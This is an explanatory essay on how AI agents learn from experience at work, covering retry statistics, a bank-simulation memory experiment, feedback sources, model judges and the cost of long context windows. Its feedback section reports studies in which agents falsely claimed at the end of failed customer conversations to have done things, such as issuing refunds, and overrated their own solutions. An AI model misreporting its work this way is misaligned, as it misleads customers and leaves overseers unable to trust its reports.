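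Published scores make it possible to estimate how often a plain retry would work. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give every task its own success probability ρ for a particular agent, and separate the luck between attempts at one task from the differences between tasks. The chance of passing one attempt and failing another is ρ(1 − ρ). Averaged over tasks, this equals pass^1 minus pass^2, so

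chance that a retry succeeds after a failure = (pass^1 − pass^2) / (1 − pass^1)

This value is zero for the consistent agent with its invoices and 75% for the erratic agent, the same as the erratic agent's chance on any other attempt. A high value means that many failures come from slips or guesses. When the value is low, a lesson might prevent more of the failures, but the value doesn't prove that one would work.

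### How failures fall as lessons accumulate

A simple model shows how fast learning could reduce failures. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Situation i makes up a share q_i of the agent's tasks. The agent fails with probability u in a situation it hasn't met before and with the lower probability v once it has a lesson, and a single encounter is enough to give it the lesson. After n tasks, the probability that it fails the next one is

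F(n) = Σ q_i [u(1 − q_i)^n + v(1 − (1 − q_i)^n)]

The term (1 − q_i)^n is the chance that situation i hasn't come up in n tasks. Since the shares add up to 1, the formula simplifies to

F(n) = v + (u − v)U(n), where U(n) = Σ q_i(1 − q_i)^n

U(n) is the chance that the next task involves a situation the agent has never encountered. Experience can reduce U(n) but does not change v. Of the four kinds of failure, slips and tasks beyond the model's ability account for most of v.

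Suppose there are 100 equally common situations, with u = 30% and v = 2%. After 100 tasks, about 37% of the situations (0.99^100) are still new to the agent, and its failure rate is about 12%. After 300 tasks the rate is 3.4%, and it never falls below 2% however long the agent works.

Real work is rarely so even. A few situations account for most tasks, and a long tail of others hardly ever occurs. One way to represent this is to make q_i proportional to i^(−a), with a greater than 1, so that situation 10 is rarer than situation 1 by a factor of 10^a. After n tasks, the agent has probably met the situations whose share is larger than about 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/a). The remaining situations together make up a share that shrinks as

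n^(−(1 − 1/a))

With a = 2, this is 1 divided by the square root of n, so halving the share of unseen situations takes four times as much experience. With a = 1.5, it takes eight times as much.

| Tasks completed | Failure rate, 100 equally common situations | Failure rate, long tail with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 12% | 3.9% |
| 300 | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 2.2% |

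The agent with the long tail improves much faster at first because it soon meets the few situations that make up most of its work. It then improves very slowly, because its remaining preventable failures come from situations so rare that it would seldom use a lesson about them. An employer would notice a large benefit in the first weeks and very little after that.

The result depends heavily on v. If v were 20% instead of 2%, the agent would still fail at least one task in five after 10,000 tasks, and more experience wouldn't bring the rate below that. The model also leaves out several difficulties. The agent may not find out that it failed, it may lose or misapply a lesson later, and the situations may change. But a lesson from one situation might help in another, which would make learning faster than the formula predicts.

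Copies of an agent can share what they learn, an advantage that people lack. If m copies put their lessons into one store, n in the formula becomes the total number of tasks across all copies. Suppose 100 copies each handle ten tasks, drawn from the 100 equally common situations. With separate memories, each copy fails about 27% of the time. With a shared memory, each can draw on 1,000 tasks and fails about 2% of the time. In the long-tail case with a = 2, a hundred times as much experience makes unseen situations ten times rarer.

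Sharing lessons between copies helps only with situations they have in common, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, and not with matters particular to one firm, such as its cleaning bill. Even in common situations, copies that meet a new problem on the same morning may all get it wrong before the first lesson reaches the shared store. A wrong lesson would also spread to every copy.

### An experiment with a simulated bank

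Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured something close to u and v for real agents in *Learning on the Job*. They used the extension of τ-bench that Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built in *τ-Knowledge*. It is set in an invented bank and, like the original, has a simulated customer and a final database check. The bank's rules are spread over 698 documents, which also mention 51 tools that the agent can use only after finding out that they exist. The average task requires between nine and ten tool calls and information from about 19 documents.

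Tablan and colleagues ran all 97 tasks four times with each of two models. Mistral Large is an open-weights model that a firm can run on its own computers, and Claude Sonnet 5 is a stronger commercial model. Neither model's weights changed. Every agent could search the bank's documents, and the researchers compared three conditions:

- In the baseline, the agent remembers nothing between trials.
- In the verdict condition, it learns after each conversation whether it passed or failed, and writes a lesson from that. After a pass it records what worked. After a failure it may record only what to avoid, because it doesn't know the right answer.
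- In the correction condition, it also receives the correct sequence of actions after each failure, along with a comparison between that sequence and what it did.

The researchers tested the verdict condition only on Mistral Large, to save money. The agents wrote their lessons as short rules stating what to do when a customer behaves in a certain way. In the correction condition, the software saved a rule only if it contained the important details of the correct solution word for word. Saved rules did not appear automatically in later conversations, so the agent had to decide to search its memory for them. All 97 tasks had their first trial before any task had its second, so a lesson had to stay in memory through many unrelated conversations before it could help.

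Tablan and colleagues also tested whether one model's lessons help another. They gave each model read-only access to the store that the other had built in the correction condition.

| Model and condition | pass^1 | pass^4 | Tasks solved at least once | Passes followed by another pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, baseline | 6.4% | 3.1% | 13 of 97 | 61% |
| Mistral Large, verdict | 10.3% | 3.1% | 16 of 97 | 88% |
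| Mistral Large, correction | 17.0% | 3.1% | 32 of 97 | 65% |
| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet's lessons | 28.9% | 9.3% | 51 of 97 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, baseline | 24.8% | 11.5% | 40 of 97 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, correction | 39.7% | 16.5% | 62 of 97 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's lessons | 31.4% | 16.5% | 46 of 97 | 78% |

Corrections and verdicts both helped, but corrections helped much more. Corrections raised Mistral Large's success rate by 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 5.7 to 15.7) and Sonnet 5's by 14.9 points (8.8 to 21.1). Verdicts alone raised Mistral Large's rate by 3.9 points. An agent told only that it failed can rule out one approach but still has to find the right one.

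The improvement appeared between trials, as expected if lessons caused it. Mistral Large with corrections passed 9 tasks on the first trial, then 18, 16 and 23. Sonnet 5 passed 26 on the first trial and 48 on the fourth, while the baselines stayed roughly flat.

The last column of the table shows the hold rate, the share of passes that the agent repeated on the same task's next trial. Even an agent without memory tends to pass the same easy tasks repeatedly, so each rate should be compared with the agent's no-memory baseline. Sonnet 5 with corrections held 83% of its passes, clearly above its baseline of 70%. Mistral Large with corrections held only 65%, hardly more than its baseline of 61%, so corrections helped it pass more tasks but didn't make those passes dependable. Its hold rate in the verdict condition was higher, at 88%, but covers fewer solved tasks, most of which it had worked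 out unaided.

Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gained from the other's lessons, even though Sonnet 5 far outperforms Mistral Large. Mistral Large's pass rate was 28.9% with Sonnet's lessons and 17.0% with its own. Part of that difference comes from timing, since Sonnet's lessons were all available from the first trial, while Mistral Large's own store started empty. By its fourth trial with its own lessons, Mistral Large was passing 24%. An employer could therefore replace the model behind an agent without losing everything the old one had learned.

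### Which failures the corrections removed

In its baseline runs, Sonnet 5 failed 291 of 387 trials (the researchers lost another trial to a technical error). Of these failures, 228 came from the 57 tasks it never solved, and the other 63 came from 29 tasks it solved in some trials but not others. It solved the remaining 11 tasks every time. By the retry formula, a second attempt after a failure would succeed only about 11% of the time, so slips can't explain most of Sonnet's failures on this benchmark, unlike those of the coding agent in *AgentLens*.

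With corrections, Sonnet 5 solved 28 of those 57 tasks at least once. But it solved four of the 28 on the first trial, before it had received any lesson about them. An agent that fails a task four times may still solve it on another try, so some of the later successes may also have been luck.

Comparing the first and fourth trials within the correction condition avoids most of this problem. On the 57 tasks the baseline never solved, the agent passed 4 (7%) on the first trial and about 22 (39%) on the fourth. On the other 40 tasks, it passed 22 (55%) on the first trial and about 26 (65%) on the fourth. Lessons helped most on the tasks the agent had consistently failed, as expected if consistent failures come from missing knowledge and occasional ones from slips.

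About half of the failures remained at the end. On its fourth trial, after up to three corrections on each task, Sonnet 5 passed 48 tasks and failed 49. In the simple model, u was about 75% and v about 50% for this agent. The bank is a deliberately hard test, so these values don't carry over to ordinary office work, but a v of 50% is far above the 2% in the illustration.

Four of the tasks show how much the effect of a correction can vary. Shi and colleagues had used them as examples of common mistakes, and Tablan and colleagues published the result of every trial. The last two columns give the number of passes out of four, first without memory and then with corrections.

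| What the customer wants | Common mistake | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The savings account with the best return | Choosing a promotional bonus over a higher basic rate | 4 → 4 | 1 → 3 |
| To dispute a charge and raise a credit limit | Handling the requests in the order the customer made them, though a pending dispute blocks the increase | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Credits for disputes that the customer claims were successful | Believing the customer without checking | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
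| The account with the highest referral bonus | Assuming that the customer means a credit card | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

The rule for choosing the correct savings account is easy to write down and apply, and Mistral Large improved once it had the correction. The credit limit task also seems to depend on a simple rule about order, but neither model ever solved it. The published results don't show why. The agent may not have found the rule, or may not have recognised that it applied. It may also have followed the rule and made a mistake elsewhere, because a task with many tool calls can fail in many ways and each episode produced one main rule.

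Corrections didn't measurably help with tasks the agent hadn't met before. Late in the first round, an agent already had lessons from most of the other 96 tasks, but its first-round success rate was about the same as the baseline's for both models. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own decisive rule. In a real bank, a lesson about one type of card might help with another. In this experiment, each lesson helped only when its own situation came back, as the simple model assumes.

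### How much weight the experiment can bear

The design favoured the lessons, because each task came back three times with the same correct solution and only the conversation varied. Since the agent had to copy the important parts of that solution into its rule, the memory may have worked partly by storing answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the agent never saw the customer's hidden instructions and had to recognise each situation from the conversation. They also argue that stored answers alone wouldn't have helped a different model. But the second model faced the same 97 tasks, so stored answers would have been useful to it too. The experiment measures learning in situations that recur almost exactly, as happens in some office work but not in much of it.

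The feedback was also perfect, whereas real customers may never report an error. The baseline may have been weaker than necessary because it used a simple keyword search of the documents. Shi and colleagues had found that some models did much better when they could explore the files with command-line tools. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, passed 24.7% of tasks that way and 17.8% with keyword search. A better search tool might have produced some of the gains that Sonnet 5 got from lessons.

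The researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, so they have an interest in a good result. They published their data and software, so others can check the numbers. They ran each condition only once. Their intervals account for the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but not for how much the results would change if the same agents started again with empty memories. An independent replication would be more useful than further analysis of these runs.

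Pass^4 can understate the benefit of lessons because it requires success in all four trials. An agent that fails a task once, receives a correction and then passes three times in a row has learned what it should have, but it gets the same zero as an agent that never passes. This is why Mistral Large's pass^4 stayed at 3.1% in its first three conditions. For an agent that learns, the success rate on later trials and the hold rate are better measures of reliability.

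### When the agent already has the information

Shi and colleagues tested whether agents fail because they lack information or because they can't use it. They put every document needed for a task directly into the agent's prompt, and two reviewers had checked that each task was solvable from those documents. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still passed only 39.7% of the tasks. Its pass^4, the chance of passing a task on all four of four attempts, was 26.8%.

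Agents needed the documents: without access to them, they passed about 2% of tasks, and most of those passes came from two tasks that test whether the agent admits it can't find something. But supplying the right documents raised the average success rate across the six model configurations only to 32%, from between 17% and 19% depending on the search method. That eliminated fewer than a fifth of the failures, and the rest happened even though the agent had everything it needed to read.

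Language models sorted the failures by cause. About 23% involved poor searching or unjustified assumptions about what the customer wanted, and about 14.5% came from products and policies that interact in complicated ways. About 5% came from taking steps in the wrong order, and about 4% from trusting the customer too much. Faults in the simulated customer explain very little, since annotators found serious faults in only 4 of 194 conversations.

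A correction can do more than a document because it contains the result of the reasoning. An agent that can't work out which of several interacting bank offers is best may still be able to follow a rule that names the right one. A lesson can therefore make possible some tasks beyond a model's ability, provided the same problem returns. If the bank changes its interest rates, the rule may be wrong, and the agent still can't work out the answer itself.

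Better models have also removed some of these failures without any lessons. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its update *τ-knowledge* that the best success rate rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% with GPT-5.5 a few months later, and pass^4 rose from 9.3% to 20.6%. The stronger agents kept searching as the conversation changed and were better at stopping once they had done what the customer asked. In a later independent ranking, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max ranks first with 51.3%. Test conditions may differ, but that is about what Sonnet 5 scored on its fourth trial with corrections, and well above the 40% that March's best model scored with the documents in its prompt.

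Better models may also make better use of lessons. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 (26%) of the 84 tasks it had never solved without them. Sonnet 5 solved 28 (49%) of its 57 such tasks, even though Mistral Large had also failed all 57.

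## How an agent finds out that it failed

In the bank experiment, the test software told the agents when they had failed and, in the correction condition, what they should have done. Deployed agents rarely get that much feedback. Before an agent can keep a useful lesson, someone or something has to notice that the result was wrong, work out which action caused it, and check that the proposed lesson is true. In the accounts department, the manager did all three. She saw the single ledger entry, recognised that there should have been two, and knew the 40% share for certain.

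A new employee can usually find someone who can tell them if they made a mistake. An agent working alone has to rely on its log, which records every tool call and result. The log is more complete than a worker's memory, but it ends when the task ends, and many errors are discovered later.

### Edits, reopened tickets and silence

An edit is often the most useful feedback, because it contains the right answer. But the manager might reword a letter only because she prefers another phrase, or correct the ledger herself without telling the agent. A reopened support ticket suggests that something went wrong but doesn't show what, and the customer may simply have a new question. An automatic check responds within seconds and often identifies the broken rule, but it covers only what somebody thought to test. For example, checking that the ledger balances won't catch a cleaning bill that was posted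 entirely to one company when it should have been split.

Feedback can also arrive too late. The sister company has paid nothing, so it has no reason to complain, and the error may go unnoticed until an auditor compares the two sets of books at the end of the year. By then the agent has made the same mistake twelve times. An employee would hear about it from the manager, but for the agent to learn from it, the harness would have to connect the auditor's remark to twelve old sessions.

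Silence is the most ambiguous signal. A customer who doesn't write back may be satisfied, may not have noticed the mistake or may have given up. If the harness records silence as approval, the agent will keep repeating errors that nobody noticed.

An agent is especially unlikely to be told that it failed when it has reported success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 customer service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones, the agent claimed at the end to have done something it had not, such as issuing a refund. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. Independent checks may discourage false claims, but the telecom tasks differ from the airline and retail tasks in other ways too.

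### When a model judges the work

A firm that can't check everything may use a second language model to read the log and decide whether the task succeeded. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 931 attempts by agents to operate phone apps. Depending on the model and the method, the judges matched the human verdict in 76% to 91% of cases. Two human annotators agreed only 88% of the time before discussion, so some attempts were hard even for people to judge. The type of error also varied with the judge's underlying model, as one tended to reject good work and another to accept bad work.

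Judges do better with a detailed list of criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents that have to follow a user's preferences, a model judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 95.7% of individual criteria. The choice of judge still matters. On *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, one automated judge, which was shown every action, wrongly passed 79 criteria and wrongly failed 69. A second automated judge wrongly passed 188.

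False claims of success are much harder for judges to detect. Advani measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more doubtful than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and none of the five models scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts tested, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks, but it was trained on conversations with known outcomes, so a firm would have to discover many of its agent's failures some other way before it could train one.

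Even an accurate judge becomes less useful as the agent improves. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time about both good and bad work, and an agent posts 200 invoices, 10 of them wrongly. The judge catches 9 of the errors but also rejects 19 correct entries, so only about a third of its rejections are justified. If the agent improves until only 2 invoices in 200 are wrong, about one rejection in twelve is justified. If the agent wrote a lesson after every rejection, it would then mostly learn to avoid things it had done correctly.

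Models are also bad at estimating whether they have succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked a fresh copy of the same model to review each solution and estimate the chance that it was correct. The last column uses the same scale as Advani's, on which guessing would score 0.5.

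| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | Ability to tell good solutions from bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, confidence fell about equally for good and bad solutions, so the reviewer got no better at finding failures. The other two models lost more confidence in the bad solutions, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. The reviewers could only read the code, not run it, and newer models may do better. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found a similar weakness in data analysis, where an agent's estimate of how well its conclusion would hold up was only weakly related to what happened when other runs repeated the work.

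### Finding the action that caused the failure

An agent that knows it failed still has to find out why. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the critical mistake in a failed run, meaning the earliest step at which a correct action would have rescued the task if everything afterwards had gone well. In 50 failed runs, its annotators found 381 mistakes, about eight per run, and only one in each run was critical. Agents had later repaired 62% of the others. An agent that learns from the first mistake in its log may well pick one that did no harm.

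The researchers then asked seven models to find the critical step in 486 failed runs that people had already analysed. The models chose the right step 42% to 53% of the time in customer service runs, which averaged 29 steps, but only 7% to 17% of the time in coding runs, which averaged 120. A method designed for this task, which tracks whether each mistake was later repaired, was right 53% of the time in customer service runs and 24% in coding runs.

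Some of this difficulty comes from the question itself. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly about the customer service runs but less well about the coding runs. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that finding the decisive step can require a lot of expertise in the subject. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that several steps can cause a failure together, so there may not be a single decisive one.

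In nearly all the customer service runs, the critical mistake contradicted either the instructions or something the agent had already seen. This is weak evidence that missing knowledge hardly matters, because the annotators were looking for mistakes that showed up in the log. A failure like the cleaning bill would not show up there, since the invoice, the supplier's record and the single ledger entry all match. The agent could not discover the 40% share from its log. Such failures are therefore among the hardest for an agent to diagnose alone, even though they are the ones a local lesson would fix most easily.

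A diagnosis helps when the log does contain the cause. Qi and colleagues turned their diagnoses into advice, which raised success by an average of 10.8% when agents retried the same tasks and 5.7% on tasks not used in the diagnosis.

### What agents gain from a hint

Much workplace feedback gives more detail than a pass or fail but less than a correction. For example, a manager may say that the figures are wrong without saying which ones. *Continual Learning Exam* tested this kind of feedback. Its 120 five-part tasks cover 89 professional roles. In one task, the agent works for a team that uses an old processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes the design lacks, uses that list to explain a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, reviews the design's security and finally writes a notice for customers.

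Each of the 17 combinations of model and harness went through the whole exam twice. In the first run, the agent had one submission per assignment and received no diagnosis if it failed. In the second, an agent that failed received the category of requirement it had missed, but not the specific item or the answer, and could revise once. The table shows the share of the 600 assignments that the agent passed and, in brackets, the share of tasks in which it passed all five assignments.

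| System | One submission | Hint and one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 42.2% (20.0%) | 47.7% (23.3%) |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | 27.0% (6.7%) | 40.2% (19.2%) |
| Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8% (11.7%) | 33.2% (17.5%) |
| OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% (3.3%) | 10.0% (3.3%) |

Sixteen of the 17 systems did better in the second run, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. The hint probably accounts for only part of that gain, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds without new information and every extra pass unlocks another assignment.

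Neither run removed what the agents had retained from earlier tasks, so the 47.7% reflects both learning and plain ability. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that measuring the value of the retained knowledge would require a matched run that resets the harness before each task. Even then, the agent would still have some help within each task, because its earlier files and application records remain available from one assignment to the next.

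The closest thing to a comparison of learning systems is a test of the same six models in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With hints, agents passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The harness clearly matters, but these two differ in more than memory.

Grading adds some uncertainty too. The automated grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements, but an assignment has about 27 requirements and the agent must meet them all. If disagreements were independent, the grader and a person would agree on every requirement in an assignment only about 42% of the time. Many of those disagreements wouldn't change the verdict on a submission with several faults, but one disagreement would be enough to fail a submission that met every requirement.

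### Checking that the lesson is true

An agent can find the right cause and still draw the wrong lesson. After the manager's correction, it might write that the sister company pays 40% of every bill for the building. An employee would probably check this with a colleague, but most memory systems save it without checking.

Huang and Ma (2026) measured how often saved lessons do harm in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*. They let four memory systems (Mem0, ACE, Trace2Skill and SkillOpt) learn from sequences of tasks that included database queries and programming, then split the stored text into single claims. They removed one claim at a time and had the agent do up to ten later tasks with and without it, repeating the test five times. They counted a claim as harmful if the agent did worse with it by more than chance would explain.

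They also tested their own check. The agent may use a claim at once if a tool's output or explicit feedback directly establishes it. If the claim generalises beyond what the agent observed, the agent has to wait until the pieces of evidence for it outnumber those against it by three, counting the task it came from. Later contradictions can remove the claim.

| How lessons enter memory | Share of lessons that did harm |
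|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12–13% |
| ACE | 19–23% |
| Trace2Skill | 26–33% |
| SkillOpt | 26–28% |
| Huang and Ma's method, with the check | 4–6% |
| The same method, admitting everything at once | 16–22% |
| The same method, making every claim wait | 5–7% |

Some harmful lessons were out of date rather than false, and others relied on information that the agent wouldn't have next time. About 2.5% of claims with no effect would look harmful in the test by chance, so the 4% to 6% may be partly noise. The test can also miss bad advice that appears twice in memory, because removing one copy changes little.

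The check also improved results. Across six kinds of task, the full method had the best overall score with each of four models, although other systems scored higher in 10 of the 24 individual comparisons.

However, the check may be too strict for rare situations. In most of the experiments, the system reviews its evidence after every five tasks, and it forgets a claim that stays below its threshold for three reviews in a row. The three pieces of evidence needed to support a generalisation must therefore appear within about 15 tasks. If they can only come from a situation that makes up 1% of the work, the chance of meeting that situation twice more in time is below 1%. The system would keep the rule about the cleaning bill, because the manager stated it outright, but would forget a pattern the agent inferred from an annual tax filing. A longer window would keep more of these lessons, but the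 system would also store more unconfirmed claims.

Losses at each step slow learning considerably. In the simple model of accumulating lessons, one encounter with a situation was enough to learn from it. Suppose instead that someone notices half the failures, the agent finds the cause of half of those, and three-quarters of the resulting lessons are sound. These are round numbers in the range of the tests above. About one failure in five then produces a good lesson. If the same holds for every encounter, then with 100 equally common situations the failure rate is about 25% instead of 12% after 100 tasks, and about 6% instead of 2% after 1,000 tasks. These estimates exclude any damage from the unsound lessons.

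### Jobs that happen only once

Developers can often avoid these problems during training by repetition. If a thousand copies of an agent attempt the same programming task from the same starting point, the training procedure can reinforce whatever the successful copies did, without anyone having to explain why it worked. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calls a task "grindable" if it allows this. Someone must be able to verify the result, and the developer must be able to reset the situation and run it many times.

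He argues that much valuable work doesn't meet this condition. Nobody can rerun a court case, an election campaign or the founding of a company a thousand times with small variations. The outcome may take years to arrive, and it doesn't show which of many decisions mattered. To become good at such work, an agent must learn a lot from a few ambiguous results, and current training methods are bad at that.

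When the outcome is the only feedback, an agent needs many attempts to learn which method works better. Telling a method that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time takes roughly 400 attempts with each, by the usual statistical standards. Finding the cause of a failure also takes repeated runs. A pass or fail can at best halve the number of suspect steps, so isolating one among 120 would take about seven well-chosen replays, and more if the results vary by chance. Replaying is possible for a coding task, which a programmer can restart from step 60, but not for a conversation with a customer who has already left.

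Huang and Ma's results offer a rough test, since their tasks include both database queries, where a wrong result usually has a cause the agent can find, and poker, where an agent can play well and still lose. They tried six ways of reusing experience with each of four models. On the database tasks, 23 of the 24 combinations beat the same model without memory, and the other matched it. In poker, 13 did better and 11 did worse. This fits Patel's argument, but the poker scores are noisy. For example, all six methods did worse with Gemini 3 Flash, partly because they were all compared with the same unusually high score that the model had achieved without memory.

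Patel's argument is weaker where people explain what went wrong. The manager's correction came from a single event that nobody could replay, yet it was enough to prevent the error afterwards. Language can carry far more information than a verdict, and models can already use it. Much of the local knowledge in an office can be put into words. A court may also explain in a written judgment why a case was lost. The argument applies best to skills that nobody can put into words, such as choosing podcast clips, and to results that come without reasons.

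People also have trouble with such results. A founder who starts only two companies can't tell from the outcomes alone which decisions were good, and probably relies on advice and on smaller signals along the way, such as whether the first customers come back. An agent could use those signals too if its harness recorded them. A person with good judgment may still learn more from them than a model can. Patel and Greenblatt both describe this gap in sample efficiency.

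Patel suggests that agents might one day practise in simulations of their workplace that they build themselves, which he calls dreaming. He cites EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from about two hours of real play by running dozens of simulated games for each real step. He considers the idea speculative because a workplace is much harder to simulate than a game. A simulation also contains only what its builder knows. An agent could rehearse the month's invoices thousands of times in a simulated accounts department, but if nobody had told it about the sister company, the simulation would accept the wrong entry every time.

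## Keeping the whole record in the context window

The simplest way to make a lesson last is to keep the whole record and put it back into the prompt at the start of every session. The manager's correction is then already in the prompt when next month's cleaning bill arrives. Unlike the agents in the bank experiment, which had to decide to look up their saved rules, the agent doesn't have to decide to look for it.

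### The case for long context

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel uses the example of six months of work because people often say new employees take at least that long to become productive. Some hope that so much experience could fit into the context window, because windows have grown a lot and models have become better at learning within a session.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a more modest version, in which the agent keeps the full record of a task in its window only while it works on that task. It then writes a few short memories, which stay in every later prompt, and detailed documentation, which it can look up when needed. A few months later, the developer releases a more intelligent model, which inherits all this text. The essay argues that this covers most of what a firm wants from learning on the job, and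 points out that a firm with its own specially trained weights might have to repeat the training for every new model.

Patel's first objection, about the size of the record, is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Testing the second, about the value of compression, requires an experiment that compares a full record with a compressed one.

### How much of six months would fit

The amount of text an agent handles varies widely between jobs, so this estimate uses three assumed rates. The lowest is 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words) a day, which might suit an agent that does short paperwork. The highest is 5 million tokens a day, from an example in *Prosaic Continual Learning* with ten tasks a day at 500,000 tokens each. Its author says those numbers are made up. Six months contain about 125 working days.

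*Large Context Window AI Models*, a price comparison by LM Market Cap, lists context windows of up to 2 million tokens. xAI's Grok 4.20, one of the models with a window that size, costs $1.25 per million input tokens. The harness sends the whole conversation with every model call, so the record is billed again each time the agent uses a tool.

Prompt caching makes this cheaper. In the standard design, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A provider can store the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so that only the new text needs full processing. This works as long as the beginning of the prompt stays the same, which suits a record that only grows at the end. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a 90% discount on cached input, according to CodingFleet, a software vendor. The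 last column applies that discount to Grok's price, and both price columns are for a hypothetical window large enough to hold the whole record.

| Tokens per day | Record after 125 days | Working days until a 2-million window is full | One reading, full price | One reading, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12.5 million | 20 | $16 | $1.60 |
| 1 million | 125 million | 2 | $156 | $16 |
| 5 million | 625 million | less than half a day | $781 | $78 |

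Even the lightest record is six times too large for a 2-million-token context window. If the harness dropped the oldest text first, the agent would lose the manager's correction around the time the next monthly cleaning bill arrived. To fit six months into the window, the agent could keep only 16,000 tokens a day, or about 12,000 words.

Even with the discount, an agent that made 100 model calls a day would, by the end of the six months, spend about $156 a day on rereading in the lightest case and $7,800 in the heaviest. Some providers also charge more per token for long prompts. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its surcharge, while OpenAI's began at 272,000 tokens and Google's at 200,000.

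Larger windows may come. In May 2026, the start-up Subquadratic announced a 12-million-token window (SiliconANGLE, *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI*, 2026). A window that size would hold almost all of the lightest record but less than three days of the heaviest. However, according to the technology site Noqta, the figure is a research result, and the model available to customers accepts 1 million tokens.

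Memory is another constraint, because the stored intermediate results grow with the text. The start-up Magic AI, quoted by Willison, estimated that a 100-million-token record would fill the memory of 638 Nvidia H100 processors for a single user of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024. Magic was promoting a more efficient design of its own, and other developers have made gains too. Willison reported in *Qwen* that comparing each token with only some of the others cut one Qwen model's waiting time on a million-token prompt from 4.9 minutes to 68 seconds.

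Patel's objection about size is therefore strong for agents that do long tasks all day, because they would need a context window about 300 times larger than the largest on sale. It is much weaker for an agent that handles a few documents a day, and further engineering could resolve it in that case.

### Finding a fact and using it

A record that fits in the window may still be too long for the model to use well. AI Central's *The million token models* argues that providers now differ more in how well their models use a long window than in its size. Meta advertises a window of 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, but independent tests suggest that the model's recall gets worse beyond 1 million. LLM Gateway, which sells access to many models, warns customers that retrieval can get worse well before the window is full.

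Amodei suggested in a conversation with Patel that a model may perform worse on long texts because developers trained it on shorter ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short tasks don't carry over well to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into it.

In a test of simple recall, the same Qwen model found a passkey hidden in a million tokens every time, but it was told what to look for. The agent in the accounts department gets an ordinary invoice and has to recognise that something the manager typed weeks ago applies to it. To find out whether agents learn from a record in this sense, researchers have to compare the same agent's work with and without the record.

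### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Continual Learning Bench*. Their benchmark has six sequences of related problems, each with a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training but can discover as it works. Two or three experts in the relevant field reviewed each sequence for realism.

Every system goes through a sequence with its history and also attempts each problem with its memory wiped. This is the matched comparison that *Continual Learning Exam* lacked. If r_with and r_without are the average scores in the two conditions and r_max is the highest possible score, then

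gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

A gain of 25% means that history closed a quarter of the gap between the system's score without it and a perfect score. The best system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole conversation in its context window. The researchers' published totals give these results for each task:

| Task | What the agent could learn | Score without history | Score with history | Gain |
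|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 radio scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 22% | 41% | 24% |
| 19 software bugs | How two code projects are organised | 37% | 51% | 23% |
| 20 sets of patient data | Which factors affect survival across studies | 0.029 bits | 0.038 bits | 7% |
| 40 database questions | What the obscure column names and units mean | 16% | 38% | 25% |
| 120 poker hands | The opponents' fixed habits | 2.6 big blinds per hand | 2.8 | 3% |
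| 12 sales forecasts | How demand grows by product and city | 43% | 83% | 71% |

The maximum is 0.162 bits for the patient data, 9.49 big blinds for poker and 100% for the other tasks. The average gain is 25.4% across all six tasks, but only 16% without the sales forecasts. In the sales task, the agent can also keep its files from one forecast to the next, including code and trained forecasting models, so some of that gain may come from the files and not from the conversation.

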